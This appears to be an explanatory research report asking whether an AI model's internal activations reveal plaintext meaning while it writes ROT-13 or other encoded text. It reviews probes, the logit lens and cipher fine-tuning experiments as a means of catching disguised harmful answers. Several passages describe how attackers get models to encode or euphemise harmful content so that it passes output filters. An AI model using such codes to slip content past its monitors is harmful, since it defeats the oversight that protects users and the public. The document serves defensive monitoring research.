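# Whether a model's internal activations reveal plaintext meaning while it writes encoded text

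## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write in code as well as in plain language. One of the simplest codes is ROT-13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that A becomes N and B becomes O. Suppose somebody asks a model to name the capital of New York in ROT-13. The model should write "Nyonal", which is "Albany" with each letter moved. "Albany" is the plaintext, the message in ordinary language, and "Nyonal" is the encoded text. A filter that checks only the output finds no dictionary word. But to produce that output, the model computes a very large set of numbers, called activations, which whoever runs the model can record. The question is whether the activations reveal "Albany".

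The question matters because attackers have persuaded models to disguise harmful answers in similar ways. For instance, when Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested its own safeguards, it found that attackers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". If the activations still carry the plain meaning while the model writes the disguised version, checking them could take little compute and catch harmful answers that a check on the text misses.

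### What a model computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Albany" may be a single token, but its ROT-13 form, "Nyonal", is rare in ordinary writing and will usually be split into several. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a model to write in ROT-13 and found that the same text took up more tokens after they converted it. A language model writes one token at a time. It processes the whole text so far, scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

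Between the text and those scores lies a stack of layers. Before the first layer, the model swaps each token for a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Every layer then computes an update to that vector and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write this as a plain sum. If h₀ is the starting vector of a token, and aₖ and mₖ are what the two parts of layer k contribute, then the vector after layer ℓ is

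h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

This running total is called the residual stream. Attention contributes a, which brings in information from other tokens. A small network called an MLP contributes m, transforming the vector at each token separately. Because of attention, the vector at the latest token can hold facts about everything before it, such as that the user asked about New York and wants ROT-13. After the last layer, an output step turns the vector into scores for each possible next token. Researchers can also apply that step to the vector of a middle layer, a method called the logit lens. Fang and Marks used it to find the word "Albany" inside a model that was writing ROT-13.

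A model with 80 layers that processes 200 tokens produces 16,000 such vectors, and nobody can read one by eye. A single number in the vector often responds to several unrelated concepts, so no one number stands for "Albany". Researchers therefore usually use a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input.

A linear probe is about the simplest kind of probe. It takes the vector at one layer and one token, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the products to get a score. A high score might mean "harmful" and a low one "benign". To find the weights, a researcher runs the model on labeled examples, records the activations, and fits the weights that best separate the two groups, leaving the model unchanged. Researchers keep the probe simple deliberately. Barez and colleagues warn that a complex probe may itself compute the property in question from other features,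 in which case its success is weak evidence about the model. For example, a powerful enough probe could in principle learn to undo ROT-13 by itself.

### Present, readable, used

The claim that activations "reveal" a meaning can mean that the meaning is present, that it is readable, or that the model uses it. The meaning is present if someone with unlimited time and computing power could work it out from the activations. It is readable if a simple tool such as a linear probe can extract it. The model uses it if the model's later computation depends on it. Writers on the subject often conflate these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

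Encryption shows how a meaning can be present without being readable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, describe a pile of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the classical theory of information the pile says a great deal about the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it. To a reader with ordinary means it is worthless. Their remedy is to measure information relative to a family V of permitted readers:

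I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Here H_V(Y) is the average penalty for the best reader in V when it predicts the label Y without any text, and H_V(Y | X) is the average penalty when the reader also has the text X. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right label. Suppose half the messages are harmful. Without the text, the best guess is 50:50, and the penalty is one bit per message. If the best reader gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on plaintext, the penalty falls to about 0.15 bits, so the plaintext holds about 0.85 bits of usable information. If no reader in V does better than 50:50 on the encrypted version, that version holds no usable information, even though it contains the same message.

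If a code is reversible, someone with the key could in principle recover the plaintext from a model's activations as a whole, since they start from the encoded text. Reading the meaning directly is much harder. In classical information theory, processing a text can never increase the information it carries about a label. But processing can increase the usable information, and Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example. If a model's layers undo the code as they process the text, a linear probe on a middle layer may succeed where the same kind of reader fails on the raw text. Otherwise, the probe will do no better than the filter. Even then, a failed probe doesn't show that the meaning is absent. Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a property is missing, since the activations may hold it in a form that the probe cannot read.

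A meaning can also be readable from a model's activations when the model does not use it. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They built training sets in which some property of the sentences, such as verb tense, had the same value in every example, so knowing it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the model's activations.

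To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to interfere with the model. One method, amnesic probing, removes the direction in the activations that the probe relies on, then checks whether the model's output changes. A large change suggests that the model depended on the information. An unchanged output doesn't rule this out, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may also hold the information elsewhere.

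An alarm can work even if nobody has shown the third claim, that the model uses the signal. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for models with a hidden trigger, which behave normally until the trigger appears in the prompt. The detector is based on the difference in activations between answering "yes" and answering "no" to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" It separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, although nobody had shown that the model relied on that difference. Whether the model uses the signal still matters against a clever attacker, who might be able to suppress a signal the model does not need without making its answer worse. Suppressing one it does need should damage the answer.

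### Reading or writing, message or label

Encoded text can be a model's input or its output. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?*, Sweigart (2026) sent several chat models a ROT-13 message asking them to call him Christopher if they understood it. A model that answers "Christopher" has read the code without writing any. In the Albany example, by contrast, the question is in plain English and the model produces the encoded text.

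A model's activations may differ between reading encoded text and writing it. A model that reads "Nyonal" has to decode the word before it can use it sensibly, but a model that writes "Nyonal" may start from "Albany" and apply the code late in its computation, or it may have seen the coded form so often in training that it produces it directly. Activations recorded while a model reads a prompt are therefore at best indirect evidence about activations recorded while it writes an answer.

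Several of the experiments closest to the question test models that read encoded text rather than write it. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined two guards, which are separate classifiers that read a user's prompt and label it safe or unsafe. They trained a probe on the guards' activations for plaintext prompts and applied it to encoded ones, and they explicitly say that their results are no evidence about models that generate answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports a similar test on encoded prompts in four models. Fang and Marks studied a model that writes encoded text. It reasoned in ROT-13 and then gave its final answer in English, so "Nyonal", the encoded form of "Albany", appeared in the reasoning, and presenting it as the final answer is a simplification. All 50 test questions asked for state capitals, so the experiment bears directly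 on whether activations reveal plain words while a model writes encoded text, but hardly at all on whether they reveal harmfulness.

Readers of activations also differ in what they return. Fang and Marks tried to recover the message itself, word by word. Other researchers have built readers that describe activations in full sentences, such as the one presented in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the internals of models. These descriptions need checking, because Barez and colleagues report that such readers often reconstruct the model's input and base their descriptions on guesses from it. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues (2025) trained a harmfulness probe that returns only a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be harmful. With a good probe, a provider could block an encoded recipe for a poison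 without learning which poison it was.

A correct label may be enough for a safety filter, but it is much weaker evidence than a recovered word that the plain meaning is in the activations. "Albany" is very unlikely to be recovered from the activations by luck, in the right place, while the model writes "Nyonal". Random guessing between "harmful" and "benign" is right half the time, and a guess based on anything that correlates with harm in the test set, such as prompt length, will do better. A flag also doesn't show that the filter has recovered the message. Sweigart's harmless request to be called Christopher tripped the safety filters of Claude Opus 4.6, which paused the chat. Still, much of the evidence on ciphers consists of such labels, and much of it comes from models that read encoded text.

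### Two ways to grade a probe

A probe outputs scores, so its quality depends on how well those scores separate harmful texts from benign ones. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, often shortened to AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

Suppose a probe gives two harmful texts scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign texts scores of 0.6 and 0.1. Pairing each harmful text with each benign text makes four pairs. The harmful text scores higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so three of the four are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

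Besides ranking texts, a filter needs a threshold above which it flags them, and any choice of threshold trades missed harmful texts against false alarms. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful texts that score above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign texts that do. To compare probes fairly, researchers fix the false-positive rate and report the true-positive rate. With the four scores above, a filter that may raise no false alarms needs a threshold of at least 0.6 and catches one of the two harmful texts, for a true-positive rate of 50% at a false-positive rate of 0%. If it may flag one of the two benign texts, the threshold can drop to 0.3, and the filter catches both harmful texts.

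When the kind of text changes, AUROC can stay the same while a fixed threshold stops working. If all four scores fell by 0.5, the AUROC would still be 0.75 because their order would be the same, but a threshold of 0.65, which used to catch the text at 0.9, would catch nothing. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar problem with unencoded text. Its probes for unsafe prompts in four models were all trained on one collection of English prompts and tested on another by different authors. On the new collection, their AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first collection caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in the second, because these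 scored lower overall. A cipher changes the text far more than a new set of authors does, so a good AUROC on encoded text does not show that a threshold chosen on plaintext would still work.

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what happens after a request is flagged. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day would flag 10,000 of them. If each flag meant a refusal, users would soon notice. Anthropic instead uses a linear probe to screen all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a stronger classifier, so a higher false-positive rate is acceptable for the probe than for a filter that refuses requests on its own.

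## How a model produces encoded text

When a model writes "pncvgny", the ROT-13 form of "capital", it seems obvious that its activations must carry the message "capital". The model computes every token from its activations, and anyone who knows the ROT-13 rule can recover the message from those tokens.

Both premises are true for a model that writes ROT-13 accurately. But the conclusion does not establish at which token the activations contain the message, who could extract it, or whether the activations are any easier to read than the encoded text.

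### What the argument proves

A model writes one token at a time, and at each step its activations need only produce the scores for the next token. In ROT-13, "capital" becomes "pncvgny" and "city" becomes "pvgl", so a model that has written "p" may still go on to write either word. Models usually pick each token at random, weighted by the scores, so the next pick may determine which word it is. The argument therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole message, or even the whole word, is present at any single token.

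The key causes a bigger problem. Call the plaintext P, the key K and the encoded text C. In information theory, the entropy H(P) measures how uncertain a reader is about P, and the mutual information I(P; C) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once the reader sees C. Suppose the key is a list of random shifts, one for each letter, which the sender uses once and throws away. One list turns "capital" into "pncvgny". Another turns "dolphin" into "pncvgny", and the two lists are equally likely. Apart from its length, then, the encoded word tells the reader nothing about the plaintext:

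I(P; C) = 0, but I(P; C, K) = H(P).

In this case, a reader can recover the whole message from the encoded text and the key together, but no amount of computing power can recover it from the encoded text alone.

The same holds for activations that contain the encoded text but not the key. A user could encrypt a message at home with such a key, paste it into a chat and ask the model to repeat it. The model would write a coherent message in code, but its activations would contain no information about the plaintext. So a model that writes a coherent message in code does not necessarily hold the plaintext.

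Activations that reveal the plaintext are much more plausible when the model composes the message itself. Such a model needs the key, either in the prompt or, for a familiar code like ROT-13, in its trained weights. Someone with the model and the prompt could then, in principle, recover the plaintext from either the activations or the encoded text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied to probes the rule that processing data can only lose information, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) spells out the result: under mild conditions, a model's representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence. A text filter with unlimited computing power could run its own copy of the model and obtain the same activations, so the information argument gives no reason to look at activations instead of text.

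The reason must be that activations are easier to read than the encoded text or, in Xu and colleagues' terms, hold more usable information. This can happen if the model's layers decode the text, or if the model starts from the plaintext and encodes it only later.

Whether a linear probe can read a message from a model's activations depends on how they represent it, as an example with single bits shows. Let P be 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a benign one, both equally likely, and let K be a coin flip, 0 or 1. Let C be 1 if P and K differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the activations hold C and K as two separate numbers. Together these determine the label, because the message is harmful exactly when C and K differ. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two numbers, and its AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. If one more layer computes P and adds it to the vector as a third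 number, a linear probe can separate harmful from benign messages perfectly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way can hold a lot of information in total but very little that a linear probe can use.

A safety filter already has the encoded text, so the relevant quantity is how much information the activations add. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring this as usable information beyond a baseline. If the baseline is the encoded text C, the activations are A and the label is Y, the gain for a family of readers V is H_V(Y | C) − H_V(Y | C, A). The gain is zero if the probe only picks up something the same reader could have found in the text, such as an unusual length.

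A model's activations may also reveal the plaintext meaning more easily when it writes encoded text than when it reads it. Xu and colleagues point out that usable information can be asymmetric, because some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. For example, a model that could encrypt its answer with somebody's public key would start from the plaintext and end with text it could not decrypt. A probe would have to detect the meaning in activations from before the conversion, and where the conversion happens depends on how the model does it.

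### Converting in the last layers

A model may compose its answer in ordinary concepts and convert it to code only at the end. Suppose the next word is "capital", which is "pncvgny" in ROT-13. At the last token before that word, the middle layers would combine the sentence so far with the instruction to use ROT-13 and arrive at "capital". Later layers would pick out its first letters, and the last layers would replace them with their encoded form, such as "pnc". At the next token, the model would have to infer from the context how much of the word it has already written, then convert the next piece.

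If a model works this way, "capital" should be readable from the middle-to-late layers at the token before the coded word and at each of the coded word's tokens except the last, where the model starts predicting the next word. The final layers should show coded letters. A harmfulness probe trained on plaintext should also do well at the same middle layers, because they would contain the concepts it learned from. Finding a plaintext word there would not confirm this prediction about the probe.

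Some direct evidence supports this order of events. Gross, Kaya and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, while it rewrote "water" with look-alike digits as "w4t3r" (*Demystifying Cipher-Following in Large Language Models via Activation Analysis*). The English word appeared around layers 22 to 24 of 32, split into fragments at layer 28 and became coded characters in the last two layers. The prompt contained "water" in English, which weakens this evidence, but the researchers report similar behavior in the task that replaced the word with its definition. Fang and Marks's discovery of "Albany" in a model writing ROT-13 fits the same pattern.

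Fang and Marks warn that their training method may have favored this result. They taught the model the code by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the original model's reasoning converted to ROT-13. The easiest way for such a small change to produce the code may be to leave the English computation alone and add a conversion at the end. A model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning, which rewards good results instead of supplying examples to copy, might have activations further from English.

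### Copying from a draft

A model can also write the answer in plaintext first, for instance in its reasoning, and then encode it letter by letter. To write "pncvgny", it would use attention to find each letter of "capital" in the draft, replacing c with p, then a with n, and so on. These steps don't depend on the word's meaning, so they would also work on a random string.

If the model drafts its answer in plaintext before encoding it, a tool that reads activations should find "capital" at the draft's tokens, in the same layers as in any other plaintext. At the coded tokens, it may find only the current letter and its position in the word. A harmfulness probe that covers the draft should detect harmful content there, while one that reads only the coded answer could miss it. A provider that can see the draft hardly needs a probe, though, because an ordinary text filter would work.

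The closest thing to a test of these predictions supports them only partly. In Gross and colleagues' translation task, the models could copy the plain word from the prompt, yet the logit lens still showed the whole word before the coded letters. But the task used common words that the models handle as single tokens, so retrieving the whole word may have been the easiest way to get its letters. A model copying a long draft might behave differently.

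A provider also can't count on the model writing a plaintext draft first. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes a statement about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, that the set of tasks it can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". That set may or may not include encoding a long answer, but the trend makes it more likely that models will encode text as they write it.

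### Treating the code as a language

With enough practice, a model might use a code much as it uses French. The pieces of "pncvgny" would be linked directly to meaning, and the model could go from the idea of a capital city to the coded word without passing through the English one. A tool that searches the activations for English words might then find none at any layer.

Whether a harmfulness probe would still work depends on whether the model uses the same internal concepts for the code as for English. If it does, the probe should work in the middle layers throughout the coded answer. If it uses separate concepts for the code, the probe could fail at every layer even though the model writes the code fluently. This would be the worst case for a defender, and the information argument alone can't rule it out.

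Gross and colleagues found one case in which a model seems to encode words directly. When Gemma 2, another small open-weight model, wrote words in a standard computer encoding, the English word never appeared in the logit lens, and the model went straight to the first two coded characters. The test words were common ones like "money" and "table", so Gemma may have memorized their coded forms. The logit lens can also miss a concept that is present in another form.

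How far two languages share concepts in a model seems to depend on how evenly the training data is split between them. In *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) trained small models on English text with two separate copies of the vocabulary, so each model learned two languages that were identical except for their symbols. They compared the vectors for matching tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.02 when the training data was split evenly and 0.28 when one copy made up 90% of it. The activations for matching sentences were also more alike with the uneven split.

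This is mildly encouraging for probes, because any cipher is far rarer than English in ordinary training data. But the models had only 85 million parameters outside their vocabulary vectors, and each copied language replaced whole tokens. ROT-13 is harder to learn because it replaces letters, which breaks up the tokens.

In *AlienLM*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that models learned a code that replaces whole tokens much better than one that replaces individual characters. They wanted to let users send private text to a commercial model without the provider being able to read it. They replaced each token with another from a secret one-to-one list, pairing tokens that looked different but had similar vectors, and fine-tuned four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the encoded text. On seven benchmarks, the models kept at least 81% of their plaintext performance on average. After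 the same training on a version of ROT-13 that also shifted digits and punctuation, they stayed near chance. Llama 3 8B solved 76% of school math problems in plaintext, 63% in the token code and none in the ROT-13 variant.

Choosing each token's partner carefully improved performance with the token code. With random pairs and the same training, Llama's score on the math problems fell to 31%. Kim and Kang measured performance but not where in the model the plain meaning was readable, so their results show that a model can work in a code after modest training, but not that it does so without going through English.

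Models may also represent ciphers somewhat like rare languages. Gross and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's activations on ROT-13 and on English, then added it to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B while it answered ordinary questions. The model sometimes switched to Swahili, Welsh or Lithuanian, none of which it officially supports. This suggests that its activations for ROT-13 are close to those for rare languages, although crudely pushing activations away from English might produce foreign languages even if they weren't.

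### How well models write in code

If the model cannot write in the code, none of these routes matters, because its output contains no coherent message and the first premise of the information argument is false.

Early chat models could barely write encoded text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 decoded ROT-13 with 21% accuracy and scored zero on every other alphabet shift, although each shift follows an equally simple rule. Its encoding accuracy was close to zero even for ROT-13. GPT-4 encoded ROT-13 significantly better than a shift by two places. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) attributes this difference to the training data, because people on internet forums use ROT-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, while a shift by two places is rare.

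Gross and colleagues ran a broader test of ten codes for a 2025 workshop. The codes replaced letters, rearranged them or turned them into other symbols, as Morse code does. For each code, they set 30 problems. In half of these, the model had to encode a given English word, and in the other half it had to find a word from its definition and encode it. The prompts included two or three worked examples and an instruction not to reason first. An answer counted only if every character was right.

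| Model | ROT-13 (of 30) | Look-alike digits (of 30) | All ten codes (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 24 | 53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5 | 13 | 66 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 30 | 299 |

The small models' answers were often only one or two characters off, so their scores understate what they had learned about the rules. GPT-5 made only one error, so it can clearly write short words in familiar codes. It is less certain that it did so without a draft, because GPT-5 is a closed model built to reason before answering and may have produced hidden reasoning even when told not to think. The test also used only 15 common words, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model can encode a long technical answer.

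Models can read a new code more easily than they can write it. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten real languages by substituting letters and gave GPT-5.1 dictionaries, examples and grammar notes for them. These aids improved its translations into English but hardly helped it write in the disguised languages.

### How well models reason in code

A harmful answer may require the model to reason as it writes, which is harder to do in code. Bafna and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), in *All Code, No Thought*, for the finding that models struggle to reason in well-known ciphers when told to do so. *Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs* suggests a possible reason, which is that turning the reasoning into an unfamiliar form competes for computation with solving the problem. If so, an attacker who wants a difficult answer in code will get a worse answer, unless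 the model can reason in plaintext first.

Fang and Marks tried to get four open-weight models to reason in ROT-13 by prompting alone, but all four failed even on "What is the capital of Hawaii?" Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded, but its weights are not public, so they could not record its activations. They therefore fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on about 85,500 examples, and it answered 72% of their 50 test questions correctly while reasoning in ROT-13.

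Each question took two steps, such as identifying the first American woman to fly in space and then the state she was born in. The right person appeared in the coded reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7%, allowing for small spelling errors. The 72% is a rough figure, partly because the answer key has mistakes. For example, it lists Atlanta for Ralph Bunche, who was born in Detroit, so a model that answered correctly would lose the point. Still, a model that gets most two-step questions right this way is clearly writing meaningful text in code.

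A 70-billion-parameter model learned to reason in ROT-13, while Kim and Kang's models of up to 14 billion parameters learned almost nothing from a similar code. This suggests that size matters, but the training and tests differed too much for a clean comparison. Youstra and colleagues compared sizes more directly by fine-tuning Llama models on a letter-substitution cipher and giving them a multiple-choice science test in both plaintext and the cipher. The gap between the two scores was smaller for larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model reasoned too poorly in the cipher to be useful to an attacker, so they ran their main experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model.

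They call this a scaling law, but it is based on one family of models, one cipher and one test, and they say it is unclear whether the trend holds for stronger models and harder tasks. GPT-5's near-perfect score on single words is consistent with the trend. If it continues, attackers will lose less by using a cipher, and models will be able to write more of the codes a probe might have to handle.

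Even the 70-billion-parameter model, after fine-tuning, could not produce usable harmful answers in two stronger ciphers: a toy version of public-key encryption and a cipher whose key changes with the message. Youstra and colleagues dropped both from their benchmark, so their harmfulness probe results cover only codes the model had learned. They expect future models to learn more sophisticated ciphers than these two.

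## Plain words in the middle layers of a model writing ROT-13

The logit lens provides the most direct evidence that a model's activations can contain the plaintext while it writes encoded text. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. It requires access to the model's weights and activations, but no training.

### How the logit lens works

As a formula, the model's output step applied after an earlier layer ℓ is

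p_ℓ = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream vector for one token after layer ℓ. The function norm rescales it to a standard size, as the model does before its real output step. W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row of weights per vocabulary token. In Llama 2 70B, the largest model that Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) examined in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, W_U has 32,000 rows of 8,192 numbers. Multiplying each number in a row by the matching number in the rescaled vector and adding the products gives the score for that row's token, called a logit.

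Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e, about 2.72, to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Albany", "Boston" and "Ny", with scores of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%.

At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual prediction. At layer 58 of an 80-layer model, it gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the last 22 layers. Skipping layers can still produce sensible words because every layer adds its update to the same running vector. Once the middle layers have computed "Albany", the vector may already line up with the row for "Albany", even if later layers will replace that word.

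However, nothing in training forces a middle layer to store its results in that form. In the early layers, the lens mostly returns noise. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which examines how models choose between writing systems, therefore uses only the last ten layers.

The lens seems more likely to miss a word than to invent one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used it to identify the answer a model had settled on at each step of ordinary reasoning, and compared its results with those of Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a separate prompt and has the model put it into words. Over 8,864 steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time at middle layers. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes found the expected answer and the lens did not. If the same holds for encoded text, finding a plain word with the lens is fairly good evidence that the meaning is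 present, but finding none is weak evidence that it is missing.

The tuned lens refines this method by adding a trained correction at each layer, so that the reading matches the model's final output more closely. That would make it useless here, because a correction trained on a model that writes "Nyonal" could learn to turn "Albany" into the first piece of "Nyonal" and so hide the word the researcher is looking for. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it would have hidden English words in the same way.

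### English words behind Chinese and French

Researchers had reason to expect English in the activations of a model writing ROT-13, because they had already found it in models writing other languages. Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. Their prompts listed four French words with Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. They chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version directly.

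In the first half of the layers, neither the English word "flower" nor its Chinese equivalent had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Chinese word then overtook it and dominated the last five layers. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages because of the training data. They do not conclude that the model translates into English and back.

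Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found the same pattern in ordinary text. They ran 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia through Llama 3 and compared the probabilities the lens gave to the next Chinese token and to its English translation. The English translation had the higher probability from about layer 17 to layer 31. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese.

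A third model, BLOOM, had a more balanced mix of training languages, and no language dominated its middle layers. The tokens closest to the vectors there were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet BLOOM's vectors for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences. BLOOM apparently had a shared representation of meaning that the lens could not decode into words. A model could represent the meaning of encoded text in the same way.

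In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences instead of single words. They had four open-weight models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in the lens. The Mandarin results avoid a problem with European languages, where some words are spelled the same as in English.

| Model | Share of Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the lens |
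|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 41% |

Aya, which had the lowest share, was trained on 23 languages, the most of the four models. Schut and colleagues suggest that a more varied training mix makes a model rely less on English, though they say size may also be a factor.

Whether a word appeared first in English also depended on the kind of word. When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat on a lake, the nouns "eau", "lac" and "soleil" first appeared as "water", "lake" and "sun", but the grammatical words "du" and "le" did not appear first in English. The lens can sometimes show a word before the model starts writing it. In a Dutch sentence, for example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", the Dutch verb for it.

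Schut and colleagues also tested whether the English-like stage affects the output. They computed a direction in the activations for a topic, such as animals, and added it while the model wrote in a language other than English. Directions taken from English sentences changed the topic more reliably than those taken from sentences in the output language. Wu and colleagues changed outputs in predictable ways by intervening with English words. In these experiments, at least, the English-like representation affected what the model wrote.

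If a model trained mostly on English processes ROT-13 like another foreign language, English words should appear in its middle layers, most clearly for nouns and verbs.

### A model that reasons in ROT-13

Fang and Marks could test this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which they had fine-tuned to reason in ROT-13. They made the roughly 85,500 training examples by having the original model answer requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations, then converting its reasoning to ROT-13.

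The training changed the model very little. It used a rank-8 adapter, in which the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, each with 8 numbers on the shorter side. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, full training can adjust 67 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter has 131,072, about 0.2% as many. The adapter also left the unembedding matrix unchanged, so the lens translated activations into words with the same matrix it would have used on the original model.

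The 50 test questions about state capitals were in English, but each described a famous person without naming them. For "the U.S. president in 1905", the model had to come up with Theodore Roosevelt, New York and Albany itself, and it wrote all three in ROT-13 before answering. Copying from the prompt therefore cannot explain why these names appear in English in the activations, though it might explain the English words in Gross and colleagues' translation task.

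As the model wrote each coded word in its reasoning, Fang and Marks computed the probability that the lens gave to the word's English translation. They averaged this probability over all 50 transcripts at each layer. The average peaked in the middle-to-late layers, around layer 58 of 80, and then fell, as the multilingual studies would suggest.

The lens readings depend heavily on the layer, as the following fragments show. All of them come from the point where the model, answering the question about Roosevelt, wrote that it knew the capital of New York. Fang and Marks made only two changes: they removed repeated words and, in the last row, kept only tokens with a high score.

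| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning, decoded | that the capital of New York is Albany |
| Lens at layer 40 | bahwa Od state en state ost fist cities ization sorts |
| Lens at layer 60 | rằng state many capital capt ital city New NY Albany ork state Albany |
| Lens at layer 58, high scores only | capital York Albany |

At layer 40, the lens output shows the topic of states and cities but not the answer. "Albany" appears nowhere in that layer's transcript, although "Roosevelt" appears several times. At layer 60, the answer appears among fragments and near-synonyms. The cleanest version, from layer 58, is missing "New" and all the small words, but its meaning is easy to guess.

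Some of the apparent noise is meaningful. "Bahwa" and "rằng" mean "that" in Indonesian and Vietnamese, and both appear just where the model was writing "that" in ROT-13. Elsewhere the lens shows a Chinese word for "therefore" where the reasoning has "so". Fang and Marks conclude that the middle layers remain anchored to English specifically. A few words are weak evidence, but these fit better with Wendler and colleagues' view that concepts lie near English but can also appear in other languages. Because of such words, a score based only on English translations slightly understates how much meaning the lens recovered.

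The lens also showed some grammatical words, such as "was", "from" and "let me", which seems to differ from what Schut and colleagues found for French. A likely reason is that ROT-13 keeps English grammar and word order and gives each word exactly one coded form, whereas the French "du" has no fixed English counterpart.

### Rebuilding the message without the key

Fang and Marks used ROT-13 because they could check the results. They wanted to know whether someone who had never seen the code could recover the message from the activations alone. The lens is unnecessary for ROT-13 itself, since anyone who recognizes it can decode it in seconds.

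The procedure takes the token that the lens ranks highest at each position and drops repeats, which are common because a coded word takes up several tokens and the lens may show the same English word at each one. This leaves a string of fragments like those in the table. Llama 8B, a small language model, is told that the string is a corrupted transcript and rewrites it as a legible paragraph. A larger model, Llama 70B, then rates how similar the paragraph is to the decoded reasoning, from 0 (every sentence is about something different) to 10 (the content is effectively the same).

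For comparison, Fang and Marks had the larger model rate pairs of transcripts from two randomly chosen questions. All 50 questions have nearly the same form, so two such transcripts share much of their wording, which makes this a stricter baseline than unrelated text. They also had the larger model rate the raw ROT-13 text, to see how much it could recognize without the lens.

Paragraphs based on layer 58 scored much higher than those based on layer 40. Averaging the scores over layers 54 to 62 barely improved on layer 58 alone. Discarding tokens whose logits fell below a confidence threshold improved the scores significantly, probably because most of the errors in the unfiltered readings are extra words, and the small model handles a missing "the" more easily than a stray "Fountain".

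Fang and Marks call the procedure unsupervised because no step translates ROT-13 or learns from translated examples. The one small exception is that they identified layer 58 as the best by comparing each layer's transcript with the true translation, which required the key. Someone faced with an unknown code could probably choose a layer without the key by reading the transcripts from several layers and keeping the one that looked most like English.

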